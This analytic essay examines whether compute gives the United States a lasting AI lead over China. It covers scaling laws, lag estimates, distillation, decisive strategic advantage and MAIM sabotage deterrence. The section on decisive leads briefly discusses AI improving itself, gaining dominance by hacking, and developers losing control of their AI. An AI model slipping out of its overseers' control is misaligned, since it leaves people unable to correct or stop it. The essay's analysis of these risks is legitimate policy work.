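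China's building boom of 2022 to 2024 came closest to brute force, since local governments built data centres with little regard for customers. This left thousands of scattered sites, many with chips that could not train a large model, and Beijing curbed the boom once the cost became clear. A change of plan would probably show first in how Beijing allocates chips. It would approve Nvidia imports in bulk, waive the requirement for customers, or give a single developer several hundred thousand of the chips that Huawei now sells to many buyers.

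## How much capability does extra compute buy?

Extra compute reliably makes AI models better, but each improvement takes several times as much compute as the one before. On recent trends, a developer with ten times a rival's training compute and equally good methods should be roughly seven to ten months ahead. Chinese developers have about a tenth of the training compute of American ones, and their models have trailed American models by seven months on average. Ten times as many chips can also run ten times as many copies of a finished model, and in 2026 large teams of copies solved research problems that people had failed to solve.

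### Scaling laws

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token of a text. Loss falls smoothly as developers spend more compute on training. Researchers call the formula that describes this a scaling law:

loss = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

C is the training compute. L₀ is the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The constants a and b come from experiments, and b is small. The table assumes b is 0.1, an invented but plausible value, and starts with one unit of removable loss.

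| Training compute | Removable loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the remaining removable loss, so halving that loss takes about 1,000 times the compute. If the exponent b were 0.05, halving it would take about a million times the compute.

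*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) traces these laws to researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company. In 2020 OpenAI's researchers extended them to Transformers, the network design behind most current language models. DeepMind's researchers corrected OpenAI's advice in 2022, finding that developers should increase a model's size and its training text in equal proportion, whereas OpenAI had favoured increasing size.

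Better prediction improves answers unevenly. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score that each amount of pre-training compute could reach on six benchmarks. The resulting curves are S-shaped, rising and then flattening towards a ceiling. Curves fitted to older models predicted newer models' scores well on four of the six benchmarks. On mathematical reasoning, newer models kept scoring higher for the same pre-training compute.

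Researchers avoid benchmark ceilings by combining easy and hard benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models capability on such a scale as a straight line against the logarithm of training compute. On that line, going from 10 to 100 units of compute adds as many points as going from 1 to 10, but takes ten times as much additional compute.

Gupta and Reddie object to using compute to measure how dangerous an AI system is. They point out that the Ukrainian military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. This is a good argument against using export controls to keep AI weapons from an enemy. It matters less for superhuman AI, which has to be good at nearly everything, because the scaling laws describe general ability.

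### Effective compute

Developers also find ways to get the same capability from less compute. They improve the model's design, the training procedure or the data, and algorithmic efficiency measures the combined saving. Multiplying the two gives effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If this year's methods are three times as efficient as last year's, a run of 10^25 FLOP produces as good a model as 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have produced a year ago.

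The formula converts a lead in chips into the time a rival needs to catch up through better methods. Suppose Country A has ten times as much compute as Country B and then stops improving, while B's efficiency triples every year. B's effective compute reaches nine times its starting level after two years, so B catches up after about 25 months.

That yearly tripling is an older estimate. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved roughly every eight months (range 5 to 14), a 2.8-fold gain each year. It covered only pre-training. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter, Anson Ho put the gain from all training improvements at about tenfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold lead in compute equals one year of training improvements. Ho called the evidence shoddy and gave an 80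 per cent range of twofold to fiftyfold.

These calculations assume that the leader stands still, but leaders keep adding chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If both countries keep up that pace and use the same methods, B stays behind by a constant number of months:

lag in years = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

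With Ho's best guess, effective compute grows 5 × 10 = 50-fold a year, so it takes log 10 ÷ log 50 = 0.59 years, or about seven months, to grow tenfold.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for B to catch up if A stands still | B's constant lag if both grow |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 40 months | 12 months |
| 3-fold | 25 months | 10 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 7 months |
| 50-fold | 7 months | 5 months |

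Because the lag is proportional to the logarithm of the compute ratio, a hundredfold deficit causes a lag only twice as long as a tenfold one, or 14 months at Ho's best guess. Likewise, if China somehow obtained ten times as much compute as the United States, with equal methods it would be ahead by less than a year. Leads would last longer if compute grew more slowly, for example because investors stopped paying for it.

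### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The gap in compute looks much larger. The United States has received about seven times as much new AI compute as China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, when all of China had about two million. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

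Epoch AI has also estimated the training compute of some individual models, though several of these figures are little more than informed guesses.

| Model | Released | Training compute, FLOP | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (China) | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139 |
| Grok 3 (US) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking (China) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145 |
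| Grok 4 (US) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145 |

DeepSeek-R1 matched Grok 3 with about one-ninetieth of the compute. That comparison overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, and this version of Grok 3 was not. xAI also seems to have used compute inefficiently, since GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with about an eighth as much. GPT-5, a fairer standard, took about 15 times as much compute as the later Chinese models and scored five points higher. According to Epoch AI, the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so five points is about four months of progress.

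A fifteenfold compute deficit should produce a lag of eight months to a year, depending on whether efficiency grows tenfold or threefold annually. The measured gap is at or below the bottom of that range. Chinese models have therefore done somewhat better than their compute predicts, but by much less than a comparison of chip counts suggests, because capability grows with the logarithm of compute.

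### The choice of benchmark

On some measures, US and Chinese models perform almost equally well. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts found a gap of 3 per cent on the LiveBench benchmark in the autumn, down from 15 per cent early in the year. DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4.

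Two models with nearly perfect scores on one test can differ greatly on harder work. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from April 2026, on nine benchmarks that it had committed to in advance. On a mathematics contest, DeepSeek scored 97 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished benchmark, DeepSeek scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Overall, CAISI (2026) rated GPT-5.5 higher by 460 points, on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5's odds are therefore about 12 times DeepSeek's, so on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93 per cent of the time.

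CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, although it matched models only two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in the result, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that a private index showed a steady gap where CAISI saw a widening one. But other evidence supports CAISI's point that the choice of tests affects the measured gap. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Many of the best open models are Chinese. Developers can train on problems that resemble a public test, so the private tests probably give a more accurate estimate of the gap.

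The followers do slightly better on cybersecurity tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that recent Chinese open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025.

The gap between Chinese and American models may have widened since the summer of 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on the same index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the lag could grow to nine months. Some of the fall is due to the index's publisher,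 which had just changed its tests in a way that slightly hurt Chinese models.

### Copying, distillation and speed

Catching up is cheaper than leading because a developer that knows something is possible does not pay for the failed experiments that came before it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which a leading laboratory finds a new approach and jumps ahead, and others then work out what it did. Open models took eight and a half months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, under five months to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and six months to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

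The compute needed to repeat an achievement also falls faster than the compute needed to extend the frontier. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked at the models that used the least compute to reach each level of capability and found that the compute required halves about every two months. If that rate is right, a country with a hundredth of the leader's compute could reproduce the leader's current model in a little over a year, but by then the leader would have a better one.

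In distillation, the most controversial form of copying, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Korea Times reports that on 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of doing this aggressively. Ho estimated that distillation could cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Developers can distil DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens of its output, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

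A much smaller model cannot learn everything from a larger one through distillation. When researchers distilled R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, into a model with 32 billion, the copy solved 73 per cent of the problems in a mathematics contest, compared with 80 per cent for R1. A copy with 1.5 billion parameters solved 29 per cent.

The newsletter Interconnects rejects distillation as the main explanation. Its article *GLM-5.3* (2026) looked at a Chinese model with about 750 billion parameters, a third as many as Kimi K3, that matched leading American models on many coding tests in August. The developer, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), said it had reused an older base model and greatly extended its post-training, in which the model attempted many tasks in simulated working environments. Distilling a rival's answers cannot supply those environments or the skill to run them at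 scale. Chinese laboratories also buy such environments from some of the same American companies that supply their rivals.

According to Interconnects, release schedules matter most. Z.ai probably publishes a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic often take months. Cloutier and colleagues count 218 days between the end of GPT-4's training and its release, and more recent delays have been nearer four months. If American laboratories hold finished models for four months and Chinese laboratories release theirs almost immediately, a seven-month gap between released models means a gap of about 11 months between finished ones. Comparing released models therefore probably understates how much capability American compute has produced.

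New American restrictions will soon test these explanations. Washington tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese customers in 2026, and Reuters reported that Zhipu AI had delayed releases because it had less access to good chips. American developers have also made distillation harder. If the gap grows well beyond its average of seven months, Chinese developers relied on American chips and models more than their own accounts suggest.

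### Methods that work only at scale

The formula for effective compute assumes that a better method helps every developer equally, whatever the size of its cluster, but some of the most important methods do not. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that methods for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, removed one modern improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

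Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but a model with all the improvements gained only 7.9-fold because they overlapped. Even after adding other improvements from published work, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than a hundredfold at small scale.

They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance and a 29th to reach a better one. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain. This included a 352-fold gain from the switch to Transformers and a further 3.7-fold gain from DeepMind's correction to the balance between model size and training text. Each was a single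 change that became more valuable as developers bought more chips.

Much of what looked like a steady stream of ideas may therefore have been two ideas whose benefits grew with compute. But the experiments used tiny models, with no more than 29 million parameters, and the calculation extrapolates their results by a factor of about 100,000. The experiments also leave out most of the gain from better data. Ho thinks data explains much of the recent progress, partly because models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute.

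*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better methods help only up to the level that compute can exploit. If a developer has 100 units of training compute, improving its methods from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but improving them further does nothing until the developer gets more chips. The paper also offers another reading of the evidence, that researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because they expected more chips every year, and might have found other methods if they had expected a shortage.

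*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) supports the case for compute more directly. It attributes progress at the frontier mainly to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training compute, with modest contributions from shared methods and developers' secrets. It finds that better methods matter most below the frontier, where they fit existing capabilities into smaller and cheaper models. This fits the Chinese record well. It also weakens Aschenbrenner's scenario in which China outbuilds America and steals its algorithms, because a stolen method that is valuable only at scale is less useful to a country with smaller clusters.

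### Does AI research need more chips or more researchers?

AI companies use much of their compute for research. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development, including training, and the rest went to serving users. Ho reports that AI laboratories spend more on experiments than on the final training runs of the models they release, and this is also true of MiniMax and Zhipu AI. Many ideas, as the OpenAI researcher Alex Paino put it, "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", so testing them properly takes large runs.

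Clever researchers might design better small experiments and so need fewer chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far researchers and chips can replace each other, using the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers can largely replace chips, but if it is below 1, progress needs both and is limited by whichever is scarcer.

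Suppose a laboratory gets ten times as many researchers but no more chips, and researchers and chips have equal weight in Whitfill and Wu's formula. If σ is 2.6, research effort rises by a factor of 4.6. If σ is 0.5, it rises by a factor of 1.8, and no number of extra researchers could more than double it.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the laboratories used far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which suggests that chips and researchers easily replace each other. But the largest models also grew, so each full-size experiment became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory could afford, σ came out at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative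 σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two results support opposite conclusions about a country with few chips, and the data are too limited to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations and assumed, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every laboratory spent a third as much on research compute as on training in every year. The version that counts experiments seems closer to how laboratories describe their work. If it is right, a country short of chips would fall behind in methods as well as in the size of its models, and AI researchers would not solve this because they too would have to wait for experiments to finish.

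### Turning inference into discoveries

Copies of a finished model can also do research outside AI. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, equivalent to about a century of continuous work by one agent.

The feat required many copies of the model but not a large share of any major country's chips. If each agent used ten H100-equivalents, a generous guess, the whole effort would have occupied 100,000 of them for less than four days. China had about 20 times that many at the end of 2025, but it didn't have the model.

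Other discoveries have needed far less compute. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude model, working with one researcher, had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. At the $10 an hour that the Carnegie researchers assumed for renting an Nvidia GB200 chip, that would pay for about 170 chips for the 60 hours.

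Whether many copies of a weaker model could do the same depends on the problem. Suppose the model has one chance in 1,000 of proving a theorem per attempt, and a computer can check every proof. The chance of at least one success is 63 per cent after 1,000 independent attempts and 99 per cent after 5,000. If the chance per attempt is one in a billion, 5,000 attempts will almost certainly all fail. Brute force therefore works best when the model is already close to good enough and answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and code-breaking. It works less well in medicine or engineering, where checking an answer may take a laboratory experiment.

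Agents working on the same problem also repeat one another's work. Economists describe this with a "stepping-on-toes" parameter, λ, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses in its model of AI research. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as much effort produces ten times as much progress. Nobody has measured λ for teams of AI agents. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of virtual researchers could be limited by how well they divide a problem and recombine the results.

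### What more chips cannot hurry

A developer with ten times as many chips can train a bigger model in the same 100 days, but it cannot train the old one in ten days, because some calculations must wait for the results of others. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists this among the limits on effective compute. Copying also takes time. Ho points out that a follower who instantly understood a rival's new method would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. If effective compute grows 50-fold a year, the leader's will grow 2.7-fold in that time.

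Very large runs need smaller trial runs first, as Berg and Ho noted. At the end of 2025, China's pooled chips could have handled a training run about 1,000 times the size of the one for Meituan's LongCat-2.0. A cautious team would scale up tenfold at a time, testing at each size whether its methods still worked. If each of the three steps took 100 days, the runs alone would take 300 days, plus time to study the results. The team could skip a step, but it would risk wasting the largest run.

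The amount of training text has to grow as well. Under DeepMind's rule, a run with 1,000 times the compute should train a model 32 times the size on about 32 times as much text. LongCat-2.0 learned from 35 trillion tokens, so a successor on that scale would need about 1,100 trillion. Developers already spend heavily on alternatives to ordinary text, such as text written by other models, tasks written by paid experts and simulated working environments. Surge AI, which supplies such data, had revenue of over $1 billion in 2025, according to Ho. A state can also pay for such data, but the experts need time to write the tasks.

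Skilled staff are even scarcer. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A national project could raise salaries quickly, but it would take much longer to train people to diagnose problems in a 10^28 FLOP training run, because hardly anyone has seen one yet.

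## Would a lead in compute be decisive?

A lead in compute could be decisive if AI sharply speeds up its own development. If AI improves steadily, and armies and businesses take years to adopt it, rivals would have time to catch up. If superhuman AI came in the next few years, the United States would hold that lead, and China has little chance of taking it before the 2030s.

### What "decisive" means

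The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He meant technological and other advantages large enough for their holder to achieve complete world domination. That is a very high bar. The United States has had the world's strongest armed forces for decades without meeting it, because it cannot disarm Russia or China without risking nuclear retaliation.

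Speed is central to Bostrom's argument. In what he calls a fast takeoff, AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in minutes, hours or days, which gives rivals no time to respond. Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that a slower jump would also give a decisive lead. Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, its owner can run huge numbers of copies and improve it much faster than people could. He expects the improved AI to then do military research and find ways around even nuclear deterrence, such as sensors that locate hidden submarines, tiny drones that disable missiles before launch, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

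If AI speeds up its own development quickly, he thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, because AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in that time. Such an AI might not need new weapons if it could shut down an enemy's forces by hacking.

On recent trends, a tenfold lead in compute is worth only about seven to ten months. The value of those months depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project forecasters behind AI 2027, estimates that a thousandfold increase in the research workforce, with every AI worker as good as the best human researchers, would make progress 25 times as fast. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study (Sytsma 2026), uses an estimate of three to six times for progress in software. A seven-month lead is worth about 15 years of AI progress at the normal pace if the speedup is 25 times, and a little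 over two years if it is four times. Nobody has measured the true figure, and factories and weapons tests would not speed up by as much as AI research.

The leader might also choose to use up some of its lead on safety. Aschenbrenner suggests that a careful developer may need to pause for six months partway through to check that its AI is safe, which would take most of a seven-month lead. A developer that did not pause would be more likely to lose control of the AI, and its country would then not have the advantage. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why anyone should assume that America would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

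### If compute decides, America is ahead

Most forecasters who think compute will decide the contest expect the United States to win. Responding to readers who thought AI 2027 had underestimated China, the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had about five times as much AI compute as China in 2024. American export controls made compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies, which were reportedly spending a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies.

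In AI 2027, Beijing pools its chips while American companies stay divided, but China still trails by three to six months through 2028. Beijing has not pooled its chips in reality, so the scenario probably overstates China's strength.

The AI Futures Project doubts that China's electricity or talent would change the outcome by 2028. It argues that having two to four times as many good researchers as America would matter little, because even a thousandfold increase in researchers would speed up research only 25-fold. This somewhat understates the advantage. If the same relationship held at smaller scales, four times the researchers would nearly double the pace of research. But on the same rough formula, and assuming that researchers and compute together account for all progress, America's fivefold lead in compute would multiply the pace by 2.4, so America would stay ahead.

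In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimates that a tenfold lead in compute would put a country one to two years ahead, about twice what recent trends imply. He describes China's strategy as "fast follow". Beijing expects to need about ten years to match American chip production. Until then it accepts slightly worse models and hopes to win by putting them into robots, drones and factories sooner than America does. Alexander considers this practical, but only for a government that does not believe in superhuman AI. If American models became superhuman a year or two before Chinese ones, he argues, a Chinese lead in drones would no longer look impressive.

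Alexander worries most that America will lose its lead by selling chips to China. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if there were no smuggling, and ten times as much if smuggling continued. If the US government allowed Nvidia to sell China its best-value chips, the ratio would fall to about two. So far, few of the H200 chips that the government now allows Nvidia to sell to China have arrived there.

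The AI developer Anthropic makes a similar case in *2028* (14 May 2026). The paper predicts that "transformative" AI, comparable to a "country of geniuses in a data center", will have arrived by 2028. It lists cheap, abundant energy among China's strengths but says that China lacks the chips and the money to use it. Anthropic thinks the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stops chip smuggling, remote access to American chips and the copying of American models through distillation.

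Compute alone would probably not produce a lead that long. Anthropic cites a study which found that tighter restrictions would leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If effective compute grows between 15-fold and 50-fold a year, an 11-fold advantage equals a lead of seven to 11 months. A 12-month lead would require a 15-fold to 50-fold advantage, and a 24-month lead would require at least 225-fold. The rest of the lead would have to come from blocking distillation and from American models helping to build their successors. Both are plausible, but the second is the same uncertain feedback that Aschenbrenner relies on. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies that its proposals would hold back.

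Anthropic expects a continuing contest over model quality, adoption at home, sales abroad and political stability. It does not predict world domination, and it writes that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. It considers model quality the most important of the four areas, but thinks China could make up for worse models by adopting AI faster.

### Four years of nuclear monopoly

Critics of the race argue that rivals catch up too quickly for any lead to be decisive. Graylin, a technology executive who has worked in the United States and China for 35 years, writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that AI has no single threshold that makes its owner all-powerful, and that competitors can and will copy whatever the leader builds. He points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested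 its own in August 1949, and in between America did not disarm the Soviet Union or stop its bomb programme.

The four-year American nuclear monopoly does not settle whether a lead in compute would be decisive. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project helped to shorten that monopoly, which supports Aschenbrenner's warning that theft could erase an American lead in AI. Unlike a bomb, AI might also be able to improve itself, in which case a monopoly of a few months might be worth more than those four years were. Still, the precedent shows that a country with an overwhelming weapon may decline to use it, even against a rival that it expects to catch up.

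A lead may be decisive only if the leader uses it. An article in Lawfare argues that an AI arms race has no finish line short of a pre-emptive war of conquest, which would probably bring nuclear escalation. Graylin similarly argues that a country which reached superhuman AI first would lose its advantage within weeks or months unless it used the AI, untested, in an all-out attack. These are strong objections to the idea that a lead automatically produces victory, but they do much less to reassure a rival, which cannot know that the leader will hold back.

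Graylin underestimates the lead. He puts the gap between American and Chinese models at two to three months, but Epoch AI puts it at about seven months and CAISI at about eight. His example of a short-lived advantage is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was released only to selected partners in April 2026 because it was so good at finding security flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched it on cybersecurity tests. But OpenAI is an American company with plenty of chips, so the example is weak evidence of how fast a country short of chips would catch up.

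### Inventing AI and using it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, objects that nations gain power by using a technology widely, which takes much longer than inventing it. He studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, for his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, and found that they took decades to spread. Electricity changed armies gradually, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. In the ChinAI article *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Ding disputes Anthropic's claim that a government could put a new AI capability into the field "in weeks, not years".

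Ding's best modern evidence is an experiment at OpenAI, in which three engineers built a software product without writing any of the code themselves. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and they had to reorganise their jobs around supervising it. Ding argues that whole economies and armies would need far longer to make such changes. Graylin writes that the American armed forces can already take more than 12 months to certify a model for classified work, and that they reportedly planned operations against Iran in 2026 with a model that was 20 months old.

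Software can spread much faster. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than they had fixed in all of 2025. An AI that finds flaws in computer systems needs no new factories or training manuals, which is why Aschenbrenner sees hacking as the shortest route to dominance. Diffusion theory is therefore more persuasive about tanks, power grids and hospitals than about cyberattacks. Ding concedes that AI could differ from earlier technologies if it accelerates its own development, but he discusses this only briefly.

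If Ding is right, it is unclear which country would benefit. Alexander thinks China is most likely to dominate in applications, because it already leads in advanced manufacturing. Graylin notes that China installs 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots and that ByteDance's chatbot has more than 100 million daily users. But Ding finds that China is slow to spread new technology through its economy. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, for example, even though China has giant cloud companies.

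On this view, China's electricity and factories would still matter because they would help it put good AI into millions of machines, whether or not that AI was the world's best. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) calls this kind of competition a "diffusion marathon" and recommends that the United States prepare for it. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Chinese policy arguably reflects the same view.

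### Which leads last?

Sytsma's study is an attempt to work out which of these two pictures is right. He models two competing economies, one of which has a temporary head start, and tracks the gaps between them in technology, in how widely they use AI, and in hardware. Imitation shrinks the gaps. Two other effects can widen them, because using AI teaches its owner how to improve it, and better AI is easier to put to use. When hardware is not the limit, and AI does not directly accelerate its own progress, a lead grows by itself if

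β × ρ > λₓ × λ_z

β is how strongly use improves technology, ρ is how strongly technology increases use, and λₓ and λ_z are the yearly rates at which leads in technology and use would otherwise fade. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, β and ρ are both 0.9 and both fading rates are 0.2. βρ is 0.81 and λₓλ_z is 0.04, so the lead grows. In another, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and both fading rates are 0.25. βρ is 0.005 and λₓλ_z is 0.0625, so the rival catches up.

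Sytsma then ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen values. The ranges in the table cover both economies where investment responds quickly to profits and those where it responds slowly.

| Length of head start | Runs in which the rival catches up | Runs in which the leader's income is 100 times the rival's within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 39–46% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 45–53% |
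| 12 months | 20–21% | 46–57% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 58–62% |

Sytsma finds that the length of the head start has almost no effect on whether the rival catches up. Catching up depends on the strength of the feedback, while the head start affects how far the leader gets within 20 years. If this is right, the most important question about a seven-month lead is how the leader's economy uses it. Sytsma also finds that a follower gains much more by responding while the gap is small.

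The percentages are not probabilities, because Sytsma had no historical data for β and ρ and drew each at random between 0 and 1. Two such numbers have an average product of 0.25, four times the 0.0625 in his own example of fast-fading leads. The simulations therefore favour lasting dominance, at least where hardware is not the limit. The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and that its owners can rely on it, which would remove most of the delays Ding describes. Even so, it shows that a country could become dominant without an AI that rapidly improves itself, if profits from AI paid for enough new chips and data centres.

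### Sabotaging the leader

A rival that feared such a future might attack to prevent it. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a form of deterrence based on that threat with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), as they called it, each great power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed likely to give its owner control of the world. The attacks could escalate from spying and covert interference in training runs to open cyberattacks and then missile strikes.

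Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the threat is credible. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that their owners cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI laboratories is lax, and a hostile power could block the supply of chips for months or years. Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM does not depend on retaliation. A state would attack to stop a project, as the United States has done with Iran's nuclear programme.

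Iran damaged three of Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in 2026, though not to stop superhuman AI. A country using brute force would be especially exposed to such attacks. Huawei's newest machines need about 12 times as much power as Nvidia's for the same 8-bit work, so a saboteur would have far more power demand to detect, and could attack transformers and transmission lines as well as chips. China could make sabotage harder by spreading its chips over many sites, but this would hinder its largest training runs.

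MAIM currently threatens America more than China, because the country closest to a decisive lead has the most to lose from sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a nation with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer a preventive war if it could neither disrupt nor copy the leader's work. A large lead in compute could therefore provoke an attack before it gave its owner a decisive advantage.

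There are serious objections to relying on this threat:

- Sabotage may not deter. Researchers at RAND pointed out that a country which gives up its AI programme loses the same thing as a country whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still push a determined country towards less risky methods and make it spend money on defences.
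- Rivals may misjudge each other. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, since better methods matter too. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A spy agency could miss a real breakthrough, or mistake an ordinary cloud-computing project for a dangerous one.
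- Progress may be too fast. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies a key assumption, that outsiders can detect some stage of progress in time to stop what follows. David Abecassis argues that AI could pass through that stage in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give it months or years.
- Covert sabotage may stop working. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if laboratories became very secure, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

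Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney have questioned whether one state could gain a decisive lead at all when America and China are only months apart.

Arnold's point about misjudgement is the most worrying, because uncertainty gives governments a reason to attack. Suppose a government thinks that falling under a rival's control would be ten times as bad as the conflict an attack would start. If the attack were sure to work, it would make sense once the government put the chance of a rival's breakthrough above one in ten. Each side knows that the other may reason this way, which gives both a reason to strike early. Secrecy would increase this danger. Hendrycks and Khoja want both sides to agree on ways to inspect each other's data centres, which would reduce it.

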